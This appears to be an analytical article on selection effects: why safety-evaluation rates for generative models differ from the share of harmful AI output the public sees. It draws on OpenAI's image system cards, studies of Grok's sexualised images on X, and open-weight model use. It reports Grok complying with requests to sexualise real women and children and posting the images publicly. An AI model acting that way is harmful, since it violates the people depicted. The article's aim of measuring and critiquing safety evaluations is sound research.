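# Selection effects in which AI-generated outputs reach the public

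## From a generated output to a public one

Selection effects in AI-generated outputs are the differences between what generative AI systems produce and what the public sees. In statistics, a selection effect arises when an item's chance of entering a sample depends on what someone wants to measure. When a restaurant displays its best reviews, the reviews are real, but passers-by can learn little from them about the average meal. Similarly, people publish only some of the enormous number of images and texts they generate with AI, and they don't choose them at random.

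This matters for AI safety because developers test their models by sampling outputs and counting the harmful ones, while most of the public sees only the outputs that somebody chose to show. The share of harmful outputs can be much higher or much lower among those the public sees than among those developers sample.

### How a model produces an output

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new material of the same kind, such as text, pictures, sound or video. The user steers it with a prompt, a written request that may include a picture. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, recommends in its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* that users describe the subject, composition, style and constraints of the image they need. No description can specify everything, so the model has to fill in the rest. A request for a dog on a beach, for example, leaves open the breed,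 the weather, the camera angle and many smaller details.

A generative model produces its output partly by chance. A language model writes in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. One unusual draw near the beginning can change all the text that follows. Many image models instead start with random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, so different noise leads to a different picture.

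Users and developers can adjust how much chance enters. In language models the main control is the temperature, a number T that divides the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. If token i has score z(i), its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the model takes the top-scoring token every time. The other control is the seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. With the same prompt, settings and seed, a model should give the same output again, apart from small numerical differences between machines. Consumer products normally take a fresh seed for each request, which is why typing the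 same prompt twice gives two different pictures.

For a given prompt, a model has an output distribution, which is the range of outputs it can give and the probability of each. An image that turns up once in a thousand draws is still part of that distribution, even though most people who type the prompt will never see it.

### How a safety evaluation arrives at a percentage

In most safety evaluations of generative models, testers assemble a set of prompts and run each one through the model, usually once. A person or another model then labels every output as harmful or harmless, and the testers divide the number of harmful outputs by the total.

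OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) is a typical example. It describes the tests and safeguards behind two image models: GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, which OpenAI built for quality, and the smaller, faster GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. OpenAI wrote prompts to provoke violations of its content policy, in areas such as sexual content, hate and violence, and ran them through the whole product with its safeguards on. Those safeguards check the request before generation, any picture the user uploads, and the finished image before the user sees it. Each prompt could end in a safe image, a block with no image shown, or an unsafe image that got past every check.

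| Outcome of the prompt | Images 2.0 (earlier model) | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 75.2% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| Blocked | 23.1% | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Unsafe image shown | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

OpenAI designed every prompt in the test to cause trouble, and it warns in the card that the resulting rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The bottom row therefore can't be read as the share of ChatGPT's images that are unsafe. On the day of the release, OpenAI reported in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. Although 1.09% of 3 billion is about 33 million, that is not a valid estimate of how many unsafe images people create each week. A valid estimate would have to account for how often users send prompts like those in the test, which the card does not estimate.

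The differences between the models are also less certain than percentages given to two decimal places suggest. OpenAI compared the models with an exact McNemar test, which suits cases where two models receive the same prompts. It sets aside the prompts on which both models had the same result and checks whether the rest favour one model more than chance would explain. None of the differences in unsafe images shown reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so the fall from 1.64% to 1.09% could be luck. The counts in single policy areas are very small. For extremism, the rate dropped from 2.56% with Images 2.0 to zero with both new models, but all the percentages in that row are consistent with a set of just 39 prompts. If the set was that size, the drop represents one image.

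OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives raw counts, which make the arithmetic easier to follow. OpenAI generated one image for each of 3,112 adversarial prompts. A model assessed every image ten times, and by consensus of those assessments 685 images (22.0%) violated policy. Of those 685, OpenAI's check on the finished image would have stopped 598 and its check on the prompt a further 60, leaving 27. Those 27 are 3.9% of the violating images and 0.87% of all the images, and either percentage reported alone would give quite a different impression from the other.

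That 0.87% is for Images 2.0, the same model that scored 1.64% when OpenAI used it as the baseline in September. The company does not explain the gap. It may have written harder prompts, changed the safeguards or counted differently. Whatever the reason, the score must depend on the safeguards, the judge and the sampling frame as well as the model. The sampling frame is the set of outputs from which a study draws its sample, and so the set that its percentages describe. In both cards it consists of outputs to prompts that OpenAI wrote to cause violations. OpenAI says much the same when it lists the limits of the September test, and adds that the automated labels may contain errors.

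The overall rate of unsafe images also depends on the mix of prompts. In September, Sunburst showed unsafe images for 2.86% of the prompts about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing and for 0.35% of the political ones. The same product would have had a higher overall rate on a test set with a larger share of wrongdoing prompts.

Testing one output per prompt also can't measure a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that any one output shows the behaviour in question, because a single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. Testers would expect a result of 1% if one prompt in a hundred produced a violation every time, but also if every prompt produced a violation 1% of the time. A user who kept regenerating outputs could eventually get a violation from any prompt in the second case, but from only one prompt in a hundred in the first.

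In part of the April test, OpenAI generated more than one image per prompt. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request before generating an image. On the first run, this mode produced so few violations that OpenAI could not measure its filters properly, so it ran the same prompts again until it had 6,944 images. Of these, 464 (6.7%) violated policy, and 58 of those got past the safeguards. That is 0.84% of all the images, almost the same as in the standard mode, because the model made fewer bad images but the filters missed a larger share of them. The published rate pools all the images, so it shows how often an image was bad but not how many prompts produced at least one bad image.

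Some evaluations measure over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests, as well as unsafe output. OpenAI (2025) scored both when it tested image generation in its earlier model GPT-4o, using prompts from three sources that included outside testers trying to break the safeguards.

OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026, with its own entry among the system cards on the company's *Deployment safety* page, so the September percentages apply to the previous release. But the argument depends on the method, which is common well beyond OpenAI.

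### The stages between generation and the public

An image that a tester scores has only been generated. Before strangers see an image in their feeds, it has usually passed through six stages, in roughly this order:

1. Request. Somebody has to ask for it. The people who want a fake photograph of a politician under arrest are not a random draw from all users, and the filtering that happens because certain people ask for certain things goes by the name of request selection.
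2. Choice of model. The user decides which system to ask, and a user whom one system refuses can try another with weaker safeguards.
3. Repeated draws. If the first result disappoints, the user can run the prompt again, or change a few words and run that.
4. Curation. A person looks over the results and chooses which to keep and publish. OpenAI advises users to refine one thing at a time and inspect the result, a sensible habit that leaves a trail of rejected images behind every finished one.
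5. Platform removal. The website or app that hosts the image may take it down, or refuse the upload.
6. Audience spread. Viewers share some posts widely and scroll past the rest.

Some systems post their outputs publicly without anyone curating them, as the chatbot Grok has done on the social network X. "Published outputs" therefore means outputs that either a person or the system itself makes visible to other people.

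OpenAI's weekly image figures count the images people create, only some of which reach the public. Some go into posts and advertisements, others into private chats or school presentations, and an unknown number go unused. The Next Web's coverage of the September release overlooked this difference when it described OpenAI's 3 billion images a week as "a vast quantity of synthetic imagery entering circulation every week". OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the count had reached 4 billion a week by November, which sets only an upper limit on how many of the week's new images the public could have seen.

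### The selection weight

A short formula connects the two ends. Let p(x) be the share of output x among everything that users generate, across all their prompts and models. Let w(x) be its selection weight, the probability that the output, once generated, is published. Then the share of x among published outputs is

q(x) = w(x)p(x) / Σ w(x)p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The top line is the amount of x that gets out, and the bottom line is the amount of everything that gets out.

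If w(x) is the same for every output, it cancels, and q(x) equals p(x). This holds whether people publish half of what they make or one image in a million, so publishing only a small part of what they generate causes no distortion unless w(x) differs between outputs.

If 1% of 10,000 outputs are harmful, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. If people publish 1% of the harmless outputs, the public sees 99 of them. The harmful share of what the public sees then depends on the rate at which people publish the harmful outputs.

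| Share of harmful outputs published | Harmful outputs published | Harmless outputs published | Harmful share of what the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 99 | about 23% |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 on average | 99 | about 0.1% |

The model is the same in every row, and a perfect evaluation of ordinary outputs would find a harmful rate of 1% each time. Yet in the first row almost a quarter of the outputs the public sees are harmful, while in the last it would take about ten batches of 10,000 for one harmful output to reach the public. The odds of harmful to harmless among published outputs equal the odds among generated outputs multiplied by the ratio of the two weights. Here the odds among generated outputs are 1 to 99, so a ratio of 30 makes the published odds 30 to 99, and a ratio of one tenth makes them 1 to 990.

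The harmful share can rise, however, without any increase in the amount of harm. If people became pickier about their harmless images and published 0.1% of them instead of 1%, the first row would have 30 harmful outputs and about 10 harmless ones. The harmful share would jump from 23% to 75%, although no additional harmful images had reached anybody. The formula also leaves out how many people see each output. Including this would require multiplying each weight by the average number of views that a published output of that kind receives.

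The same formula also describes the filters inside a product, which do some selecting before even the user sees a result. In OpenAI's September test, Sunburst responded to prompts in the sexual category with a safe image 10.4% of the time, a block 89.1% of the time and an unsafe image 0.52% of the time. OpenAI calculates these rates over all prompts, including blocked ones, which produce no visible image. Among the images that got through, the unsafe share was 0.52 out of 10.92, or nearly 5%, and for the older Images 2.0 it was about 17%. The counts are again small (the percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with one unsafe image for Sunburst and four for Images 2.0), so the exact values are unreliable.

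The weights for the later stages are mostly unknown, and they could plausibly favor either harmful or harmless outputs. Someone who makes an image to humiliate a classmate publishes it because it is harmful, while someone who gets a gory picture by accident deletes it and tries again. Platforms remove some of the content that breaks their rules, but viewers may spread shocking content before it is removed. A person who wants dangerous instructions has good reason to keep the answer private, so that output may do great damage without ever counting as published.

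A typical safety evaluation estimates something close to p(x), using prompts the testers chose and one ordinary output for each, whereas the public encounters q(x). The central question is whether such evaluations misjudge the harm that follows a model's release and, if so, in which direction and by how much.

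## Who makes the request: Grok's public images on X

For most AI images the selection weight is unknown, because outsiders can't see what users generated and then threw away. The images posted on X by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, are an exception. When a user mentions Grok's account in a thread and asks for a picture, Grok posts it as a public reply before the user can inspect it or choose the best of several.

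*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) contrasts requests to Grok on X with the older way of making non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexualised images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Someone who wanted such an image had to find a tool, supply a photograph of the victim, generate the image in private and then find somewhere to post it. On X, a single reply is enough, because the tool is part of the site, the photograph is often already in the thread, and generating the image also publishes it.

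The selection weight is therefore close to 1 for every image that Grok generates in a public thread, and the harmful share of the images the public can see equals the harmful share of the images Grok generates there. That share still depends on what people ask for. Sort the requests into kinds, and let r(k) be the share of requests that are of kind k. Let e(k) be the elicitation probability of a harmful output for that kind. Then

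harmful share of generated outputs = Σ r(k)e(k)

where the sum runs over all kinds of request. The developer influences e(k) through training and safeguards. Users determine r(k), and that is where request selection comes in.

The case doesn't isolate request selection perfectly. The public threads omit posts that users delete or X removes, as well as images that people make privately in Grok's separate app or website. Some people probably went to Grok because they had heard it would comply, so they were choosing a model as well as a request. Requests are also public, so one person's request can give others the idea. But the threads avoid the main difficulty in interpreting AI images elsewhere, which is that someone may have generated many images in private and posted only the worst.

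### The surge and the restrictions

In late December 2025 X introduced a feature that let users edit any image on the platform with one click. The feature's popularity surged on 29 December, according to *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), a report by the British non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) put the turning point on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Their counts, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, show that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

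These counts show that requests changed so quickly that a test set copied from Grok's request mix in mid-December would have been out of date by New Year's Day. They can't separate the effect of the feature, which changed what Grok could easily do, from the effect of Musk's post, which changed only what people asked for.

On 9 January (8 January in Conger and colleagues' account), X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January, it added technical restrictions meant to stop anyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing. In the following week, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored such requests, though it still made some milder edits. They also found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website.

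Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X in January 2026, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), still listed the British investigation as open on 14 October. By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding.

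The Commission's case falls under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. The case was still undecided on 3 December, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). X had by then produced three annual risk reports under the Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk.

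Grok was still generating banned material after the January restrictions, according to a September report from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection that Hutchinson (2026) describes in *X continues to host CSAM content*. In November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that the states allege the company deliberately gave Grok weak safeguards to attract users. No court has yet ruled on that claim.

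### Three counts from the peak

*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, covered the first days of the surge. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering by content. One of Google's Gemini models labelled 53% of the images as showing a person in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar fractions. Bouchaud also reports that 94% of all images showed a person and that 55% of those showed minimal attire, which implies about 52% of all images, a negligible difference from 53%. Bouchaud does not describe the collection as a random sample or claim that the results generalise beyond it.

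The people who asked Grok for images were largely not the people who appeared in them. For the same report, Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and at least a quarter of them requested an image. Nearly all the mentions were replies to other posts, and in 97.5% of those replies, the person mentioning Grok had not written the post they were replying to. Only 30% of the people requesting images had a face in their profile picture, but software classed 83% of those faces as male.

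CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It counted an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or sexual fluids. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3.0 million of all the images posted. The tool had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged images that were sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the tool flagged.

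Sampling adds little uncertainty to the 65%, since the 95% margin of error for a random sample of 20,000 is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images either way on a total of 3 million. The definition of "sexualised" matters far more. If a woman posted her own beach photograph and asked Grok to make the sky bluer, the result would count as sexualised. CCDH did not look at the requests or the original photographs, so it warns that no one can tell from its figures how many images lacked the subject's consent. Harrison Dupré nevertheless writes of millions of non-consensual images, which may be true but can't be established from CCDH's count.

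Conger and colleagues used a larger sample and a narrower category, sexualised images of women. They used one model to find images of women among 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January and another to decide whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. Their deliberately cautious estimate was that at least 41% of Grok's images fell into this category. Applied to the 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, that comes to 1.8 million.

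Part of the gap between 41% and 65% arises because the lower figure leaves out men and children. If women made up 81% of the people in CCDH's sexualised images, as they did in Bouchaud's images of minimal attire, CCDH's figure for women alone would be about 53%, which would account for roughly half the gap. A stricter definition of sexual content probably explains much of the rest.

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports an even narrower count. The detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream of images it watched on 31 December. CCDH's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute over eleven days. Both could be correct, because Copyleaks counted only images it judged non-consensual in the stream it could observe, while CCDH counted a much broader category and extrapolated to everything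 Grok posted.

### The estimate for images of children

CCDH identified 101 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised images of people who appeared to be children. Each sampled image represents about 231 of the 4.6 million images, so CCDH estimated that the full set contained 23,338 such images.

Chance matters more here because the count is small. When events are rare and independent, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, or about 10 for a count of 101. A 95% range extends about two standard deviations in each direction, from 81 to 121 images. Multiplying by 231 gives a total of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

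That range covers only sampling error. CCDH used AI to find candidate images and then had people confirm that the person shown was clearly under 18. This review removes false positives but can't recover images the AI failed to flag, and it would exclude teenagers whose age was unclear. Both lower the estimate. Vergnolle gives the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse material, but the estimate is the middle of a range rather than its lower end, and CCDH's category includes children in swimwear, whether or not the law would class the image as abuse material.

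Bouchaud found only 30 images of girls and very young women in minimal attire in a collection of the same size. The difference between 30 and 101 is too large to be due to chance, but it may come from the earlier dates, the different criteria or the way Bouchaud gathered the images.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH also found 29% of the sampled images of children still accessible on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok had posted them. The sample had only 101 such images, so the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The true share was probably higher, since some images stayed available at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. The removed images had already been public, so removal only shortened the time in which people could find them.

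### From 65% to 3%

Fontana and colleagues studied the period after the restrictions. At random times of day between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they used ten research accounts to open the page that lists Grok's replies, and saved the twenty or so most recent conversations on each visit. They collected just over 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041.

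They then used Qwen3.5, an open-source model, to identify conversations in which the user had explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. The model flagged 2,643 conversations. One of the researchers read all of those and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so consent was possible. Excluding those cases, the share is 2.94%.

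| Study | Dates | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec to 1 Jan | 20,000 images | Person in minimal attire | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec to 8 Jan | 20,000 images | Photorealistic sexualised person, swimwear included | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 Jan | 525,000 images | Sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb to 27 Mar | 50,041 conversations | Explicit request to sexualise a real person, and Grok complied | 2.94% to 3.05% |

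The definition changed along with the date, so the figures in the last column don't show that X's restrictions cut the problem by more than nine tenths. The woman with the bluer sky counts in CCDH's 65% but not in the 3%. The 3% also excludes swimwear pictures of invented people and sexualised pictures that Grok produced without an explicit request. Nobody knows what share of CCDH's images would have met the later definition, and it could be anything from a small minority to nearly all of them.

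The unit changed too. CCDH counted images, while Fontana and colleagues counted conversations, and a conversation in which Grok produced several pictures counts once.

Even with identical definitions and units, the difference between January and March would reflect several causes. The January craze may have faded by itself. The paywall changed who could ask, so the mix of requests would have shifted even if Grok had kept answering them as before. Only the restrictions of 14 January aimed directly at how Grok answered. Fontana and colleagues point out that they have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether the share rose or fell. It probably fell, though by an unknown amount, since the number of images dropped sharply after the paywall and Grok often ignored requests to undress people later in January. A useful first step would be to label a sample of conversations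 from early January, with the requests included, by the March definition.

The 3% figure is uncertain because images were missing from 1,436 conversations. X's moderators or the users themselves may have removed some of these images, and those would be more likely than average to be harmful. If all 1,436 conversations had involved non-consensual imagery, the share would have been just under 6%.

The automatic screening may have missed more cases. To check Qwen3.5, three of the researchers labelled 100 conversations it had marked as positive and 100 it had marked as negative. The published recall of about 98% is consistent with one missed case among the 100 negatives. The model marked about 47,400 conversations as negative, so at that rate it would have missed about 470 cases, and the true share would be about 4%. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate such a low rate precisely, so the true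 share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Fontana and colleagues think it likely that the model missed few cases, but the recall they cite comes from a sample in which it had marked half the conversations as positive, compared with only about 5% of the full set.

### A small group of requesters

In the February and March data, 839 (4.2%) of the 19,998 users who asked Grok for an image accounted for all 1,526 confirmed cases.

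| Users | Number | Confirmed cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed case | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more | 170 | 857 | 56.2% |
| Nine most active (included in the row above) | 9 | 309 | 20.3% |

The nine most active users averaged 34 cases each. Without their 309 cases, the overall share would have been 2.4% instead of 3.05%. A handful of people taking up or dropping the habit could therefore move the figure by more than half a point. The usual formula for sampling error treats the conversations as independent, so its margin of 0.15 points is too small.

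Repeat requests were probably more common than the table shows. Fontana and colleagues sampled Grok's replies instead of recording them all, so someone who made five such requests in those weeks might appear once or not at all. Some of the 669 users with a single case must belong in the second row.

They conclude that restrictions on repeat requesters could reduce the problem without eliminating it, and their counts give a rough upper limit on the reduction. If X had banned each user immediately after a first confirmed case, it would have prevented 857 − 170 = 687 of the cases in the sample, or 45%. This assumes perfect detection and that nobody came back with a new account. The other 55% were first cases, which only a safeguard that acted on the request or the image could have stopped.

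It is harder to tell whether the January surge was equally concentrated, because Bouchaud gives only an average of about 2.4 images for each of the 8,500 users. The surge multiplied Grok's output fourteenfold in days, so it probably drew in many people who would never have sought out a dedicated deepfake site, but these data don't establish that.

### Typical answers to the requests people made

Nobody filtered Grok's images before they were published on X in January, so if 65% of the published images were sexualised, about 65% of the images Grok generated there were too. The harmful images therefore can't have been mostly rare results that turned up once in a thousand draws and became visible because people selected them.

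The studies don't give Grok's elicitation probability directly, because they sampled images, or conversations that contained one, and so didn't count requests that Grok refused in words. But the probability can't have been tiny. If only 1% of requests for sexualised pictures had succeeded, users would have had to make 300 million public requests in eleven days to get 3 million such pictures. That is more than three requests for each of the 83.5 million people who used Grok in a month at the end of 2025, according to an estimate that Vergnolle cites. It is much more likely that Grok often did what users asked on the first attempt.

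If a model usually responds to a certain kind of request with a harmful output, sampling one output per prompt is enough to detect the problem, as long as the test includes requests of that kind. Suppose a model complies with 80% of requests to sexualise a photograph of a real person and produces a harmful image for 0.1% of all other requests.

| Share of prompts that ask for a sexualised real person | Harmful share of outputs |
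|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 3% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 48% |

A tester whose prompts matched the top row would report that the model was harmful 0.9% of the time. Drawing a hundred outputs per prompt would make that figure more precise but no closer to the 48% the public would see if requests matched the bottom row. The tester would do better to report the 80% separately because, unlike the average, it stays valid when the mix of requests changes, and anyone who later learns the real mix can use it to calculate the overall rate.

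Testers also have to recognise the relevant requests. Fontana and colleagues found that users seldom asked for an explicit picture from scratch. Most asked for modest changes to an existing photograph, and three quarters of the confirmed cases combined at least two types of change. Many of the changes could pass as ordinary photo editing to someone who read only the request. The harm came from the combination of the photograph, the request and the result, sometimes built up over several turns of a conversation. A model could therefore refuse every blunt written request for pornography in a test set and still comply with most of the requests people made on X.

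## Which model the user chooses

Everyone who tagged Grok on X was asking the same product for an image. Elsewhere, people can choose from thousands of image models, and determined users tend to settle on the one least likely to refuse them, often one that no large developer has tested. A developer can therefore measure its own product accurately and still learn little about where most harmful images come from.

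### A weighted average of models

Let π_m be model m's share of all the outputs people generate, and let p_m(x) be the share of output x among that model's outputs, given what its own users ask for. If people publish every output with the same probability, the share of x among published outputs is

q(x) = Σ π_m p_m(x)

where the sum runs over all models. If the selection weights differ, the sum gives the share among generated outputs instead, and the weights then apply to it as before.

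Suppose people generate a million outputs with two models. A guarded model produces 95% of them, and 0.01% of its outputs are harmful. An unguarded model produces the other 5%, and 20% of its outputs are harmful.

| Model | Outputs | Harmful outputs | Harmful outputs if the guarded model becomes ten times safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 950,000 | 95 | 9.5 |
| Unguarded | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
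| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,095 | 10,009.5 |

The unguarded model produces 99% of the harmful outputs, so a tenfold improvement in the guarded one lowers the total by only 0.85%. If the stricter safeguards annoyed some users into switching to the unguarded model, about 430 extra outputs from it would cancel that reduction. That is one for every 2,200 outputs the guarded model produces.

The 20% rate depends on the unguarded model's users as well as on the model. Some of those users chose it because another product had refused them, so a tester who sent the same model a typical mix of requests would find a lower rate. A tester cannot measure π_m by testing a single model, because π_m depends on what people do with all the others.

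### Models outside any developer's tests

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no company checks the requests or the images. Users also make and share small add-on files that adapt a model to a particular style or person. *ImageGem* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) has data on 242,889 of these add-ons, made by 19,003 uploaders on a single model-sharing site. A developer testing a base model before release can't test the variants that other people will later build from it.

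Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, looked for variants that imitate real people. They found 34,439 tagged "celebrity" on the same site, with 14.9 million downloads in total since November 2022. One user had uploaded 975 of these, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed just one. They also labelled by hand 15,349 of the more popular variants, from two model families on two sites. About 2,080 of these depicted identifiable people, 96% of them women.

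Downloads are a poor guide to the number of harmful images. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, and using a model on one's own computer leaves no public record, so one download might lead to thousands of images or none. A variant that depicts a real person is also not necessarily meant for sexual images. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy" and 0.2% "nude", but the site banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to leave such tags off. Labels on paid requests are similarly unreliable. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 321 deepfake requests, of which 297 were labeled "safe for work".

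People who don't want to run a model themselves can use a website that does it for them. *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024, recording what each one advertised without uploading any photographs. Nineteen specialised in undressing women, and only ten mentioned that the user needed the subject's consent. The cheapest paid plans averaged $0.31 an image. Five sites sold access to their model for others to resell, so there may be fewer models than sites.

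The best evidence on which models people use to make sexual images and videos comes from Cui, Wu and Zhang's *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026). They collected 80,366 posts made between 27 January and 8 March 2026 on a 4chan board where users ask each other for sexual images, and identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each one. Two families of open-weight models accounted for 42.4% and 15.3% of the images it could assess, and a single open-weight model accounted for 66.5% of the videos. They found only a small number of cases in which people had misused general-purpose products with content restrictions.

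Those percentages omit 2,363 images in which only the clothing had changed, because the detector often mistakes such edits for real photographs. Nudification sites specialise in this kind of edit, so their share is probably larger than reported. The shares also depend on where the images are collected. A researcher who had collected harmful images from X that January would have concluded that nearly all came from one well-known company's product.

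### Newer open-weight models

Open-weight image models appear to be getting less safe. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, released between October 2022 and early 2026, on a set of prompts, nine in ten of which were adversarial. The share of images that an automated judge labelled unsafe rose by about 6 percentage points per release year. The rank correlation between release date and unsafe share was 0.58 (p = 0.015), so the trend is statistically significant but has many exceptions.

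To test whether training data could be a cause, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same model several times, changing only the data. As the share of unsafe training images rose from zero to 9.6%, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 26.4%. On harmless prompts, it stayed at about 1% regardless of the training data, so the difference between the models would not have shown up in innocent use or in an evaluation made up of ordinary requests.

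After the team removed every flagged image from the training data, the model's share of unsafe outputs was still 16.6%. When they trained that model further on a small set of safe photographs, the share rose by 8.7 percentage points. A user-made variant can therefore be less safe than its base model even if its maker didn't intend it, and the base model's test results may not apply to the variant.

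The trend counts each of the 17 models equally, so it describes the models available rather than the ones people use. The family that led on 4chan in early 2026 first appeared in 2022. If many users stay with old models they have already adapted to their purposes, a less safe model released this year may have little effect on the total.

### Counts of child sexual abuse imagery

People who make child sexual abuse imagery have an especially strong reason to avoid products that monitor requests. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such imagery online and works to get it removed, reported in its *AI CSAM Report 2026* that it had assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse material in 2025.

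The rate of growth depends on what one counts. The 8,029 items were 14% more than in 2024, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026). Reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (The Independent, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. If the IWF counted both years the same way, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, as the material shifted heavily from pictures to video.

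Category A, the most severe grade under UK law, accounted for 65% of the AI videos and 43% of the videos made without AI. Selection at any stage before an analyst found the videos could have raised the AI share, so it can't be taken as the rate at which video models produce extreme material.

AI material is also still a small part of what the IWF handles. The IWF confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The 491 reports with realistic AI material were about 0.16% of that total.

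### Specialists who generate for others

Many people who want such images never choose a model at all. They ask someone who has already chosen one.

MrDeepFakes, a website where people watched, requested and sold sexual deepfake videos, was the largest open market for them until it closed in May 2025. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected the site's public data in late 2023, when it hosted 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views. Over 95% of the videos came from 657 accounts, about a third of those that had ever uploaded one. The forum had 830 paid requests, nearly 95% of which received a reply. Only 58 posts stated a price, and these prices ranged from $1 to $1,500, with an average of $87.50.

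The client paid for the specialist's judgement as well as the software. The specialist chose the tools and the source footage. One satisfied client said he received an early sample and that the specialist worked his feedback into the final video. The rejected versions stayed on the specialist's computer, so a public video could be the only one kept from many attempts.

Sellers also selected what to show the next client. Almost a fifth of their replies to paid requests linked to a portfolio of videos they had already posted on the site. By the time Han and colleagues tried to open the videos, 1,948 were gone. Creators had taken down most of those marked as deleted, apparently to display only their best recent work. A sample of the remaining videos would therefore reflect the sellers' standards as well as what deepfake software could do.

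On 4chan the specialists mostly work for free, and demand far exceeds supply. Cui and colleagues found 16,876 requests and could match only 22.6% of them to a result. The share fulfilled is probably higher, because they matched by comparing faces and some faces were unclear. Sixty-one providers who used a consistent name and posted at least five items made 21% of all items, and the most active made 780. Because 91% of posts on the board are anonymous, production may be even more concentrated.

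Providers receive so many requests that they can be selective about victims. Six of the ten most active providers had opened threads with rules about whom they would depict, and some accepted only private individuals. Some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Requests also peaked when the most active provider opened new threads, so the availability of providers seems to create some of the demand.

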